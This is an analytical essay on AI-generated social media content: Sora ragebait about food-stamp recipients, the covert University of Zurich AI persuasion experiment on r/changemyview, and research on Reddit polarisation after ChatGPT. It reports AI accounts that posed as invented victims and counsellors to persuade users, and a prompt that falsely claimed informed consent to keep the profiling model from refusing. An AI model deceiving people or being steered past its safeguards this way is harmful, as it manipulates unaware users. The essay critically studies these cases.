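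Even an intact label helps only viewers who notice it and care, and a labeled video can still spread. A Fast Company journalist uploaded Sora videos to an old YouTube channel, with the watermarks visible and YouTube's "altered content" flag switched on. The videos got 21,400 views in about a week, while the channel's most popular earlier video had taken three years to reach 2,600. The clips were harmless, such as one of a falling wedding cake, so viewers could enjoy them without being fooled.

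### Money and politics

TikTok and other platforms pay some users according to the response their videos get. Rianna Walcott, who researches Black communities and technology, calls the SNAP clips "outrage farming" in Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business*. She says content does not have to be accurate or even interesting if it brings in viewers.

Meta does not publish what Instagram pays, but influencers told 404 Media that they had recently earned about $100 to $120 per million views. At that rate, the Atlanta clip's 1.7 million views would be worth roughly $170 to $200 in total, but they were spread over several posts and platforms, so no single poster is likely to have received that much. TikTok's payments also rise with the time people spend watching, according to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, and this puts a 15-second clip at a disadvantage.

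An occasional hit earns more. During the Los Angeles fires, one AI account posted a video of firefighters rescuing baby animals that got 23 million views, worth perhaps $2,300 to $2,800 on the same assumptions. Dexerto's *YouTuber reveals staggering amount of money he makes posting quick “AI slop”* reports that a student in the Philippines made $9,000 in one month from AI cartoons about a kitten. He spent one or two hours on each video, far longer than it takes to write a Sora prompt. His income also suggests that AI videos can make money without provoking anger.

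Nobody has published the earnings of the accounts that made the SNAP videos, or shown that they were enrolled in a payment scheme. The evidence about their motives is indirect. what.if1411 labelled its clip as AI, which someone trying to deceive voters would have little reason to do. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos on social media, told HuffPost that he had messaged another TikTok account to say it would never be paid enough to justify the damage. The owner deleted the video without replying. Deleting it looks more like the act of someone seeking views than of a committed campaigner, although a campaigner might also delete a video after someone had noticed it.

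The political motive is easier to see in the people who shared the clips than in those who made them. Axios found a user who identified a SNAP video as fake but still urged others to share it because it supported the user's views about fraud. A clip shared for that reason can work as propaganda even if its maker only wanted income. Sometimes the makers also have political aims, as in the Russian disinformation campaigns against Ukraine that used Sora videos. But most clips come with no information about who made them, and the same video of a woman shouting in a shop could be made for income or for politics.

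### What viewers believed and felt

The best evidence of how viewers reacted is a New York Times analysis of more than 3,000 commenters on a TikTok video, apparently the Atlanta clip, in which a woman tells a reporter about selling food stamps. The Times used AI tools to help classify the comments. Nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if the video were real. Hundreds called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms, while others attacked government assistance.

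The comments are good evidence that the clip fooled many people, but they don't show what share of viewers believed it. If they came from the post with nearly 500,000 views, the commenters amount to about 0.6% of those views. Viewers who recognised the fake may have scrolled on without commenting. Some commenters may have been playing along, and the Times could not tell whether any comments came from fake accounts. Axios writes that the videos "seemingly" turned commenters against SNAP, but people who attacked the programme in the comments may already have opposed it.

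*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 973 American adults each watched 18 short videos, half of them made with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants correctly classified 62.5% of the videos as AI-generated or not, or about 11 of the 18, compared with nine expected from guessing. Overconfident participants were more willing to share the videos and more inclined to think that people had made them. This is a correlation, so overconfidence may not be what made them want to share.

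The result may not apply to the SNAP clips. The study used everyday scenes with the sound removed, whereas the SNAP clips depended on speech, and badly synchronised speech was one of the signs that many of them were AI-generated. But the study's participants knew they were looking for AI. People scrolling through TikTok have no such warning, and they have little reason to check a video that confirms what they already believe.

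Recognising a fake may not protect people from its effects. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake (an AI-altered video of a real person) worsened participants' opinions of a politician even though they found the video hardly credible. PsyPost reports a similar experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe such videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded within a week, though people on social media may see another such video the next day. Utah Valley University announced in *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) that deepfakes shaped voters' opinions as much as real videos did, and that most viewers failed to recognise them.

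There is also evidence that AI video has no special emotional power. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text, and a long text with AI images, as materials for experiments on international relations. The video did not produce the strongest emotional response, although the researchers had expected it to. A written rumour about food stamps might therefore have made people just as angry if it had reached as many.

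No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI videos of welfare recipients make viewers angrier or less willing to support food aid. The deepfake studies concern individual politicians, while the SNAP clips showed unnamed women whom viewers could take as typical of millions of people. The clips could plausibly have hardened some opinions, but view counts and comments are not enough to establish that they did.

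### What the companies did

OpenAI told Axios that Sora videos had visible, moving watermarks and that it acted on misuse it detected or that users reported. It did not answer when HuffPost asked whether the SNAP videos broke its rules. Earlier that autumn, the company had stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. That remedy does not carry over to videos of invented food-stamp recipients, who have no estate to complain and no likeness to protect. The new app's safeguards against false stories were also weak. When NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* (2025) tested it with 20 false claims, it produced realistic videos for 16.

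By early December 2025, TikTok had announced stricter rules on disclosing AI use and new controls over how much AI material users see. YouTube was using Sora's invisible watermark to add labels automatically, but the Times found dozens of unlabeled Sora videos there. Meta said it could not label every AI video.

OpenAI then closed Sora for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the announcement on 24 March and linked it to a shortage of computing power. The company told Engadget that the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. The app and website closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies' software use the model. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) covers civil-society groups' complaints that the closure did nothing for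 people the videos had already harmed.

The Sora model may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a new company that makes AI tools for film production. The company's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research lead, Bill Peebles, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of the report. The two sides had not settled terms. Ragebait makers still have other software after Sora's closure, since OpenAI itself had described the app as one of dozens of similar tools, many with no safeguards.

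## The secret AI accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to pose as ordinary members of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. They tried to change the minds of individual people, who did not know they were in an experiment, whereas the makers of the food-stamp videos and the delivery hoax wanted a crowd to react.

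The forum, r/changemyview, had nearly 4 million members. Someone posts an opinion they hold but accept may be wrong, such as that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and others try to change their mind. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta" (Δ). Moderators enforce politeness, and they ban bots and AI-generated comments unless the user discloses them.

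### How the experiment worked

In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, about a month after the researchers had told the moderators. The researchers had started with 34 accounts. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their comments from other users. The other 13 together posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day. The moderators put the total number of comments at about 1,700.

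The researchers described their method in a draft they circulated anonymously, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the models that wrote the reply received only the post. In the "personalisation" condition, they also received a description of the poster. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

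For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

A separate model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the model's instructions, which suggested looking for clues such as regional slang, memories of college and the subreddits a person visited. The instructions also falsely stated that these users had given informed consent, presumably because the researchers feared the model would otherwise refuse.

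Some accounts invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape by a 22-year-old woman when he was 15. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found accounts posing as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had been treated badly at a foreign hospital.

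### The persuasion rates and their weaknesses

The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Condition | What the writer had | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | The post and guesses about its author | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | The post, plus training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
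| Human baseline | Ordinary direct replies to posts | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the AI comments won deltas between three and nearly seven times as often as human ones. Profiling the posters seems to have helped very little, since the difference between the first two rows is far smaller than the margins of error.

The human baseline is low because it averages over everyone who replied, including people who quickly wrote a single line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post gets 40 direct replies, five careful and 35 careless, and the poster gives one delta, to a careful reply. The success rate is then 2.5% for all human replies but 20% for the careful ones. A machine that wrote as well as the careful humans would look eight times as persuasive as people in general.

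The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing the AI with experienced users, who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year and had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised comments did better than about 98% of these experts. But the experts were presumably mostly telling the truth about themselves, while the AI could claim whatever past suited its argument. The rates therefore measure the combined effect of arguing well and lying, and the draft gives no way to separate the two.

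Another weakness is that the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. A poster who dislikes the replies may well be more likely to delete the post and less likely to award a delta, so dropping these posts could raise the AI's success rate. The researchers do not say whether they treated the human comments the same way.

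If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of 404 Media's reporting, gives the researchers' final count as 137 deltas. Divided by the moderators' figure of 1,700 comments, that is about 8%, or roughly half the average rate in the draft. Some of the 1,700 came from shadow-banned accounts, so other users could not have awarded them deltas.

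The draft was not peer reviewed. The researchers wrote this short summary while the experiment was still running and later decided not to publish a full paper. Outsiders therefore cannot examine how the researchers built the human baseline or repeat the extra tests mentioned in the draft, such as one that adjusted for how soon each comment appeared.

The researchers also did not know whether everyone they dealt with was human. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. If some were, and AI does help, the true human rate is even lower than 2.7% and the draft understates the machine's advantage. Bots among the posters would matter more, because a bot might award deltas for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The count by La Cava and colleagues suggests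 that machine-written text was rare in discussion forums up to the end of 2024, though it was a cautious minimum. Undetected AI use is probably a smaller problem than the choice of baseline.

A delta also records only that someone publicly admitted to reconsidering something. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed.

The conclusion that AI can out-argue most people is nevertheless probably right, because much better evidence now supports it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI persuaded people more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them beforehand and stood to win £1,000. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching,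 the experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*, written in the month after the disclosure, had already called the Zurich research flawed, and there is now little reason to rely on that research for the size of the effect.

The researchers also concluded that AI accounts could blend into a community unnoticed, because no member had ever raised the suspicion that AI wrote their comments. That silence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations of bad faith. The moderators had to assure members that the rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts in the announcement, so anyone who had suspected an account earlier had good reason not to say so publicly. Reddit's own systems had also caught 21 of the 34 accounts in the first two weeks.

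### What the comments contained

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which let outsiders examine them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments, with a median length of 226 words, from 33 of the accounts. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label each comment separately according to written definitions of identity claims, claims to authority, agreement and disagreement, and eight known errors of reasoning.

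Jaidka and Ahmed then checked 100 of the model's identity labels and found no systematic mistakes. Two checkers reviewed 400 of its reasoning-error labels and found several recurring problems, such as comments marked as biased when they only described someone else's bias. After Jaidka and Ahmed tightened the definitions, the model's labels matched the two checkers' judgments 94.7% and 96.0% of the time. The paper acknowledges that these figures are probably a little high, because the second test used the same 400 examples that had guided the corrections.

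In 657 comments, or 42.9%, the accounts claimed a first-person identity, such as a job, an ethnicity or an experience. All of these identities were invented, and the rape survivor and the shelter worker were extreme examples of a common practice.

The model also labeled 46.1% of comments as "identity targeting", which Jaidka and Ahmed define as a reference to the other person's characteristics. But their published examples include comments that mention teenagers or American tourists only because they are the topic, so the figure does not mean that nearly half of the comments used what the researchers had guessed about the poster. In total, 67.2% of comments had at least one of the two labels.

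Claims to authority were even more common. Of the comments, 74.8% appealed to an outside source such as a law or a study, 64.7% appealed to personal experience, and only 3.9% mentioned formal credentials. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of the same forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority. The contrast is suggestive, but those studies used other threads, and no one has yet compared AI and human comments within the same threads. Jaidka and Ahmed also emphasize that 93.3% of the AI comments contained disagreement, which is less surprising because the forum requires every direct reply to disagree with something.

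The availability heuristic, in which a vivid case stands in for evidence of how common something is, was the most frequent error of reasoning, appearing in 43.8% of comments. Judging likelihood by how well something fits a stereotype appeared in 40.5%, and answering an easier question than the one at issue appeared in 40.4%. The paper's summary also highlights confirmation bias, the dismissal of contrary evidence, but it ranks fifth of the eight errors in the detailed counts, at 24.4%.

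There is no human baseline for these errors, and people online also often argue from one vivid case. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with these features won more deltas, and the archive does not record which condition each comment belonged to. Their analysis is good evidence of what the accounts did and how much they relied on made-up experience, but not of why posters changed their minds.

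### The dispute over consent

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Propagandists can use the same models, and earlier studies had mostly tested persuasion on paid participants who knew they were in an experiment. The researchers wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" to learn how people respond when they suspect nothing. They added that a person had reviewed every comment, that none argued for harmful positions, and that the volume was negligible for such a busy forum.

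The claim about awareness is partly right. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant chatted with an AI that argued against their opinion, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. So disclosure would probably have altered the Zurich results, though perhaps by making the AI look more persuasive. Tomaino's participants, however, knew they were in a study and were misled only about their partner. This method lets researchers study the deception without planting fake people in a real community, but participants argue about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, which few of them can care about very much.

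The moderators said that they would have refused permission, and that the research showed nothing new. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids experimenting on members, but it can't show how people behave in a live argument, so the claim that the research showed nothing new goes somewhat too far. The moderators' complaint about deception is much stronger. People had come to the forum to discuss their opinions with other people, and the researchers profiled them from their old posts and replied through AI accounts that posed as victims.

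The researchers' defence covers keeping the accounts secret, but not inventing victims. A covert account could have argued about sexual violence without claiming to have suffered it. The researchers' safety check makes the false claim harder to excuse, because it means someone on the team read the survivor's story before or after it was posted and saw nothing wrong with it.

The moderators did not object to research in general. One told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum was happy to help academics who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in. AI can also be used openly in such settings. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot helped even when participants knew it was a bot.

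The researchers also relied on the approval of their university's ethics committee, but this is not much of a defence. According to the university's account in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee received a proposal in April 2024 for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers ignored at least the last part of it. According to the moderators, they also switched from the "values based arguments" in the original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

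Outside researchers were mostly harsh. Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied online communities for over twenty years, gave the verdict quoted in The Atlantic's headline. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified when research has high social value, but that informed consent is a cornerstone of ethical research. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment unethical without qualification, although they want researchers to be able to run experiments on such questions. But some readers of Retraction Watch thought the question urgent enough to outweigh the harm, and one argued that the researchers had only exposed trust that was already misplaced.

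In response to the moderators' complaint, the university initially said that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the project "yields important insights", the risks were minimal, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators replied that publication would encourage others to run similar projects.

Two days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team. By 30 April the university had said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It promised an investigation and a stricter review process, including consultation with online communities before experiments. The researchers then offered the forum a full apology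 and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Meanwhile, one of them had told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to a message quoted by The Atlantic.

No lawsuit appears to have followed, and neither Reddit nor the university seems to have announced how the legal demands or the investigation ended. The decision not to publish may discourage imitators, as the moderators hoped. But the draft was already public, so its persuasion rates still circulate without the full data needed to test them.

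### Effects on the forum

Many members were angry. The Atlantic quotes them calling the experiment "violating" and "infuriating", and trust came up repeatedly in the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he had joined the forum after leaving most other social media because of its hostility, and that the experiment left him feeling violated. He also thought the researchers meant well and were right about the danger.

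Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job without that trust. A Retraction Watch reader said their willingness to change their mind online depended on feeling that they were talking to a real person, and they expected to become unpersuadable if AI comments became common.

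These are reactions and predictions. No published study appears to have measured whether, after April 2025, members posted less, awarded fewer deltas, or more often accused each other of using AI. The people who commented on the announcement are likely to be the most upset, so their replies are a poor guide to how the millions of other members felt.

The researchers compared how often human comments won deltas before and during the experiment, and found no significant difference. That comparison ends before users learned about the accounts, so it cannot show whether they lost trust afterward. The accounts' comments were also popular while users thought people had written them, collecting more than 20,000 upvotes by the researchers' count. Any harm to the forum probably came mostly from users learning about the experiment.

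Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward and had since refined its automated detection. By late May it was also stepping up efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). It introduced labels for bots in March 2026.

Researchers could still measure the effect on members, because posts and deltas are public. They could compare the months before and after the announcement with the same months on another debating forum. The second forum would be essential because people on Reddit had plenty of other reasons to become suspicious of AI in 2025.

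## Whether political argument on Reddit grew angrier after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares comments in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from the three months before and the three months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It reports that comments became more partisan but slightly less hostile. The fall in hostility looks real, though tiny, but the rise in partisanship is probably an artefact of the method.

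### What the researchers measured

The data consist of 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors. Wang and colleagues also collected data from the same six months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes. They kept only people who had posted in the forum between June and the start of December 2021, so that newcomers could not drive the results. This also excludes accounts created later, including any covert AI accounts like those on r/changemyview.

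The study measured political slant with a list of phrases that one party used more than the other in the 2021 Congressional Record, such as "gun violence" and "voting rights act" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices" for Republicans. It scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), then classed commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average score from June to December 2021.

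The score depends heavily on the topic. "Money laundering" is on the Republican list, so a comment accusing Donald Trump of it would count as conservative. Users classed as conservative-leaning wrote half of all the comments, which is surprising in a forum with a reputation for being liberal. The researchers compared their score with seven machine-learning measures of political slant, and the best of them explained less than 0.1% of the variation. The link was statistically significant, but almost any link would be in a sample of 6.9 million comments.

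Software scored each comment for hostility and toxicity. Hostility averaged 0.504, with a standard deviation of 0.121. Toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.173, but half the comments scored about 0.003 or less.

### Why the rise in partisanship is doubtful

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in slant from before to after 30 November 2022 and subtracted the change around the same date in 2021, which was meant to represent an ordinary winter. Their published figures also allow a reader to work out the two changes separately:

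| Authors | Change in winter 2021–22 | Change in winter 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Neutral | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither liberals' nor conservatives' comments moved noticeably in the winter of ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the difference in the last column comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues, however, read the column as liberals' comments becoming more liberal and conservatives' more conservative.

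The way the researchers sorted users probably caused that earlier movement. If you pick the people who rolled highest on a die and ask them to roll again, their average will drop, even though the dice haven't changed. This is called regression to the mean. In the same way, someone who happened to discuss gun violence in October 2021 might count as liberal-leaning and then spend January discussing gas prices. The sorting used comments from the whole autumn of 2021, which was also the "before" period of the comparison year, so users' scores were bound to drift back towards the centre that winter. This drift was over by late 2022, and subtracting the earlier drift from the later lack of movement made it look as though users had polarised.

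This would also explain why the change appears in the week of ChatGPT's release, when few people could have been using it to write comments. The sorting period had ended almost exactly a year earlier, on 1 December 2021.

The apparent effect was about four times larger among less active commenters (fewer than about 20 comments in the sorting period). Wang and colleagues suggest that these commenters were using ChatGPT, partly because their comments became longer and more predictable relative to the year before. But an average based on a few comments is also less reliable, so it tends to move further back toward the overall average when measured again. These commenters' scores also barely changed in the winter of ChatGPT's release.

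The researchers also repeated the analysis with false release dates. Moving the date back a year produced effects of +0.0033 for liberal-leaning authors and −0.0030 for conservative-leaning ones, about as large as the main result but in the opposite direction. Moving it back six months produced +0.0036 and −0.0020. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that no polarisation was under way before ChatGPT. But a sound method should produce an effect near zero for a date when nothing relevant happened, and regression to the mean predicts both reversals.

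Even taken at face value, the effect is small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers call it substantial because it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift would move a comment past a great many others. The researchers acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not that the two sides moved apart in absolute terms.

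### The small fall in hostility

The hostility result does not have this problem, because the researchers did not sort authors by hostility. Hostility hardly changed in the comparison winter and fell by about 0.004, or about 3% of a standard deviation, in the winter of ChatGPT's release. If you picked one comment from before the release and one from after, the later one would be less hostile about 51% of the time.

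By measures of toxicity and emotion, political argument on r/politics did not grow angrier in the three months after ChatGPT appeared. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, which was only borderline significant. Wang and colleagues describe this drop as moving a median comment into the least toxic 20%, but a median comment was already harmless. Scores for anger, fear, sadness and surprise hardly changed.

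The paper presents the fall in hostility as a decline in affective polarisation, but the fall was about as large between allies as between opponents. Conservative-leaning users' hostility dropped by 0.0058 in replies to each other and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. People seem to have become very slightly less rude in general, which isn't evidence that the two sides disliked each other less.

Average hostility can fall because people change how they write or because different people are writing. If a forum's rudest member stops posting, for example, the average falls even though nobody has become more polite. The main analysis compared each author with their own average, which largely rules out the second explanation, and found that the same people wrote slightly milder comments. A second analysis, which gave each author equal weight on each day they posted, found nearly the same fall.

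They may have been discussing milder subjects, since someone who is rude about abortion may be polite about a budget vote. The analysis does not control for subject, and the news changed a lot that winter. The midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, so the "before" period contained a national campaign and the "after" period did not. However, hostility that autumn was slightly lower than in autumn 2021, which counts against the idea that the campaign had raised it. In December a House committee referred Trump for criminal prosecution, and in January Republicans needed 15 ballots to elect a Speaker, which may have amused liberals more than it angered them. Wang and colleagues' false-date tests cover slant but not hostility. With only one other winter for comparison, the study can't separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that was different about the winter of 2022–23.

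### Could so little AI text change the average?

La Cava and colleagues conservatively estimate that the machine-written share of long comments in r/politics peaked at 1.28%. That peak came six months after Wang and colleagues' data end. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports a similar result from a different detector, which flagged fewer than 1% of 3,000 longer comments from contentious political subreddits in 2024.

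The effect of AI comments on a forum's average toxicity is their share of all comments multiplied by how much their toxicity differs from that of the rest. If 1.28% of comments were AI-written and had no toxicity, the average would fall by 0.0128 × 0.173, or 0.0022, which is about the size of the observed fall.

Those few machine-written comments probably do not explain the drop in hostility. To lower the average by 0.004, they would each have to score about 0.31 below human comments, or roughly 0.19, whereas three-quarters of all comments score above 0.43. If machines had written 5% of comments, a difference of 0.08 would be enough, and chatbot prose could well be that much milder. But 5% seems high for the first three months after ChatGPT's release.

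Detectors also miss comments that people wrote with some help. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave some participants in an experiment a chatbot to consult while they discussed set topics. Only 13% to 16% of these participants' comments directly overlapped with the chatbot's text, because the participants mostly used it for ideas and facts. Undetected rewriting could also lower toxicity. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* that rewriting by GPT-4 cut the average toxicity of comments from 0.18 to 0.08. If these scores are comparable to those for r/politics, rewriting 2% of r/politics comments this way would account for the whole fall in toxicity.

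Wang and colleagues favour an indirect explanation, in which polite AI comments made human users more polite too. They base this on their finding that hostility also fell among comments they classified as human. But they labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, so 30% would get that label even if people had written every comment themselves. Three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed, so most of those labels must be wrong. The comments classified as human probably were nearly all human, which suggests that people did write slightly more mildly. But AI comments were so rare that they would have needed a remarkable influence to cause this within three months. Hostility also fell about three times as much among active authors as among the less active ones who supposedly used ChatGPT. Other events, or an ordinary difference between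 two winters, seem more likely causes.

The unreliable labels also weaken the paper's explanation for the rise in partisanship. Replies labelled AI-assisted leaned further towards the political slant of what they answered, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. But the labelled comments were also longer. A long reply in a thread about gun control will probably contain the words "gun violence" whichever side its author is on, and that phrase alone makes it count as liberal.

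An average also gives every comment equal weight, but readers mostly see the comments that votes and engagement ranking push to the top. A few inflammatory AI posts could reach most of a forum's readers even as the average hostility of its comments fell.

### Experiments with AI help

Experiments avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning who uses AI. In a 2024 experiment by Shahid and colleagues, 103 people from India and the United States wrote comments on Reddit threads about Islamophobia and homophobia, about half of them with GPT-4's help. Other participants compared pairs of comments and judged the one written with AI more constructive 64% of the time.

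However, the researchers found that GPT-4's rewriting changed the writer's opinion in 12 cases (12.7%), mostly when that opinion was mixed. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and the model's version supported same-sex marriage. Some of the improvement in tone may therefore come from removing the disagreement. People who edited the model's suggestions tended to make them more toxic again.

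Møller and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2025 with 680 Americans, who talked in groups of five on a site resembling Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. Each of the other groups had one tool based on GPT-4o: a chatbot, feedback on drafts, conversation starters, or a choice of ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

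All four tools made comments longer. With the chatbot, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. But all four also led to more dislikes. People who had the chatbot or the conversation starters rated the other comments as less informative and lower in quality, and people who had any tool except the ready-made replies gave lower ratings to the replies they received. These results suggest that polite AI text can still annoy readers, which a toxicity score would not show.

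When people used the ready-made replies in the political discussion, they chose the agreeing one 51.3% of the time, although it was one of three options. This could make a discussion calmer simply because fewer people disagree. The participants were strangers with ten minutes to talk and no audience, so they had little reason to start a fight.

AI can also take part in discussions openly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. The researchers worked at the University of Zurich, as did the team behind the secret accounts on r/changemyview. Groups of four or five discussed whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and raised one that nobody had mentioned.

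In the second experiment, groups without the bot mentioned 15.4 different arguments on average. Groups with a bot labelled "AI Moderator" mentioned 16.6, and groups with a bot labelled "Moderator" mentioned 17.4. The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. The bot did not make participation more equal, and when it acted as a moderator in the second experiment, people felt that the discussion represented them less well.

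In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) found a similar broadening among 221 students who used nine discussion threads over four days. Without AI, 63% of participants received no reply. That fell to 27% when ordinary AI agents joined in and to 21% when the agents had personas based on real Reddit users. Some of this drop presumably came from the agents' own replies, but the students' contributions also became more varied, as their average similarity to each other fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. With only nine threads, a few lively students could have affected the result.

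The same researchers also had AI agents continue real Reddit threads by themselves. The agents were more positive and much less toxic than the people in the original discussions, but they repeated each other far more. The average similarity between comments was 0.54 for ordinary agents and 0.46 for agents with personas, compared with 0.23 for humans.

### Why assistants are polite, and when they are not

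A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, including arguments. Companies then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, and raters usually prefer politeness to abuse. This later training gives the model's writing a recognisable style. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that models without this training wrote more human-like social media replies than versions trained to follow instructions.

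Language models can be instructed to write either respectfully or offensively. Before the main experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers sent toxic political messages to a chatbot they had instructed to be respectful, and all of its replies were non-toxic. They had produced the toxic messages by instructing a language model to write offensively, and someone who wants ragebait can do the same. Even in Shahid and colleagues' experiment, where the task was to be constructive, one request to GPT-4 was "Make them sound dumb for being so bigoted".

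A model can also become more hostile without being asked for insults. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real X users during the 2024 US election by replying to tweets those users had answered. Many of the replies were neutral when the models were given only a user's political leaning. When given the user's profile and past tweets instead, the models exaggerated, using more partisan hashtags, emojis and toxic language than the real user did. About 45% of DeepSeek's replies for Republican-leaning users were recognisably Republican when it was given only the leaning, compared with about 95% when it was given the profile and tweets. Covert accounts could show the same effect, because giving a model real posts to copy is an obvious way to make it sound less like a chatbot.

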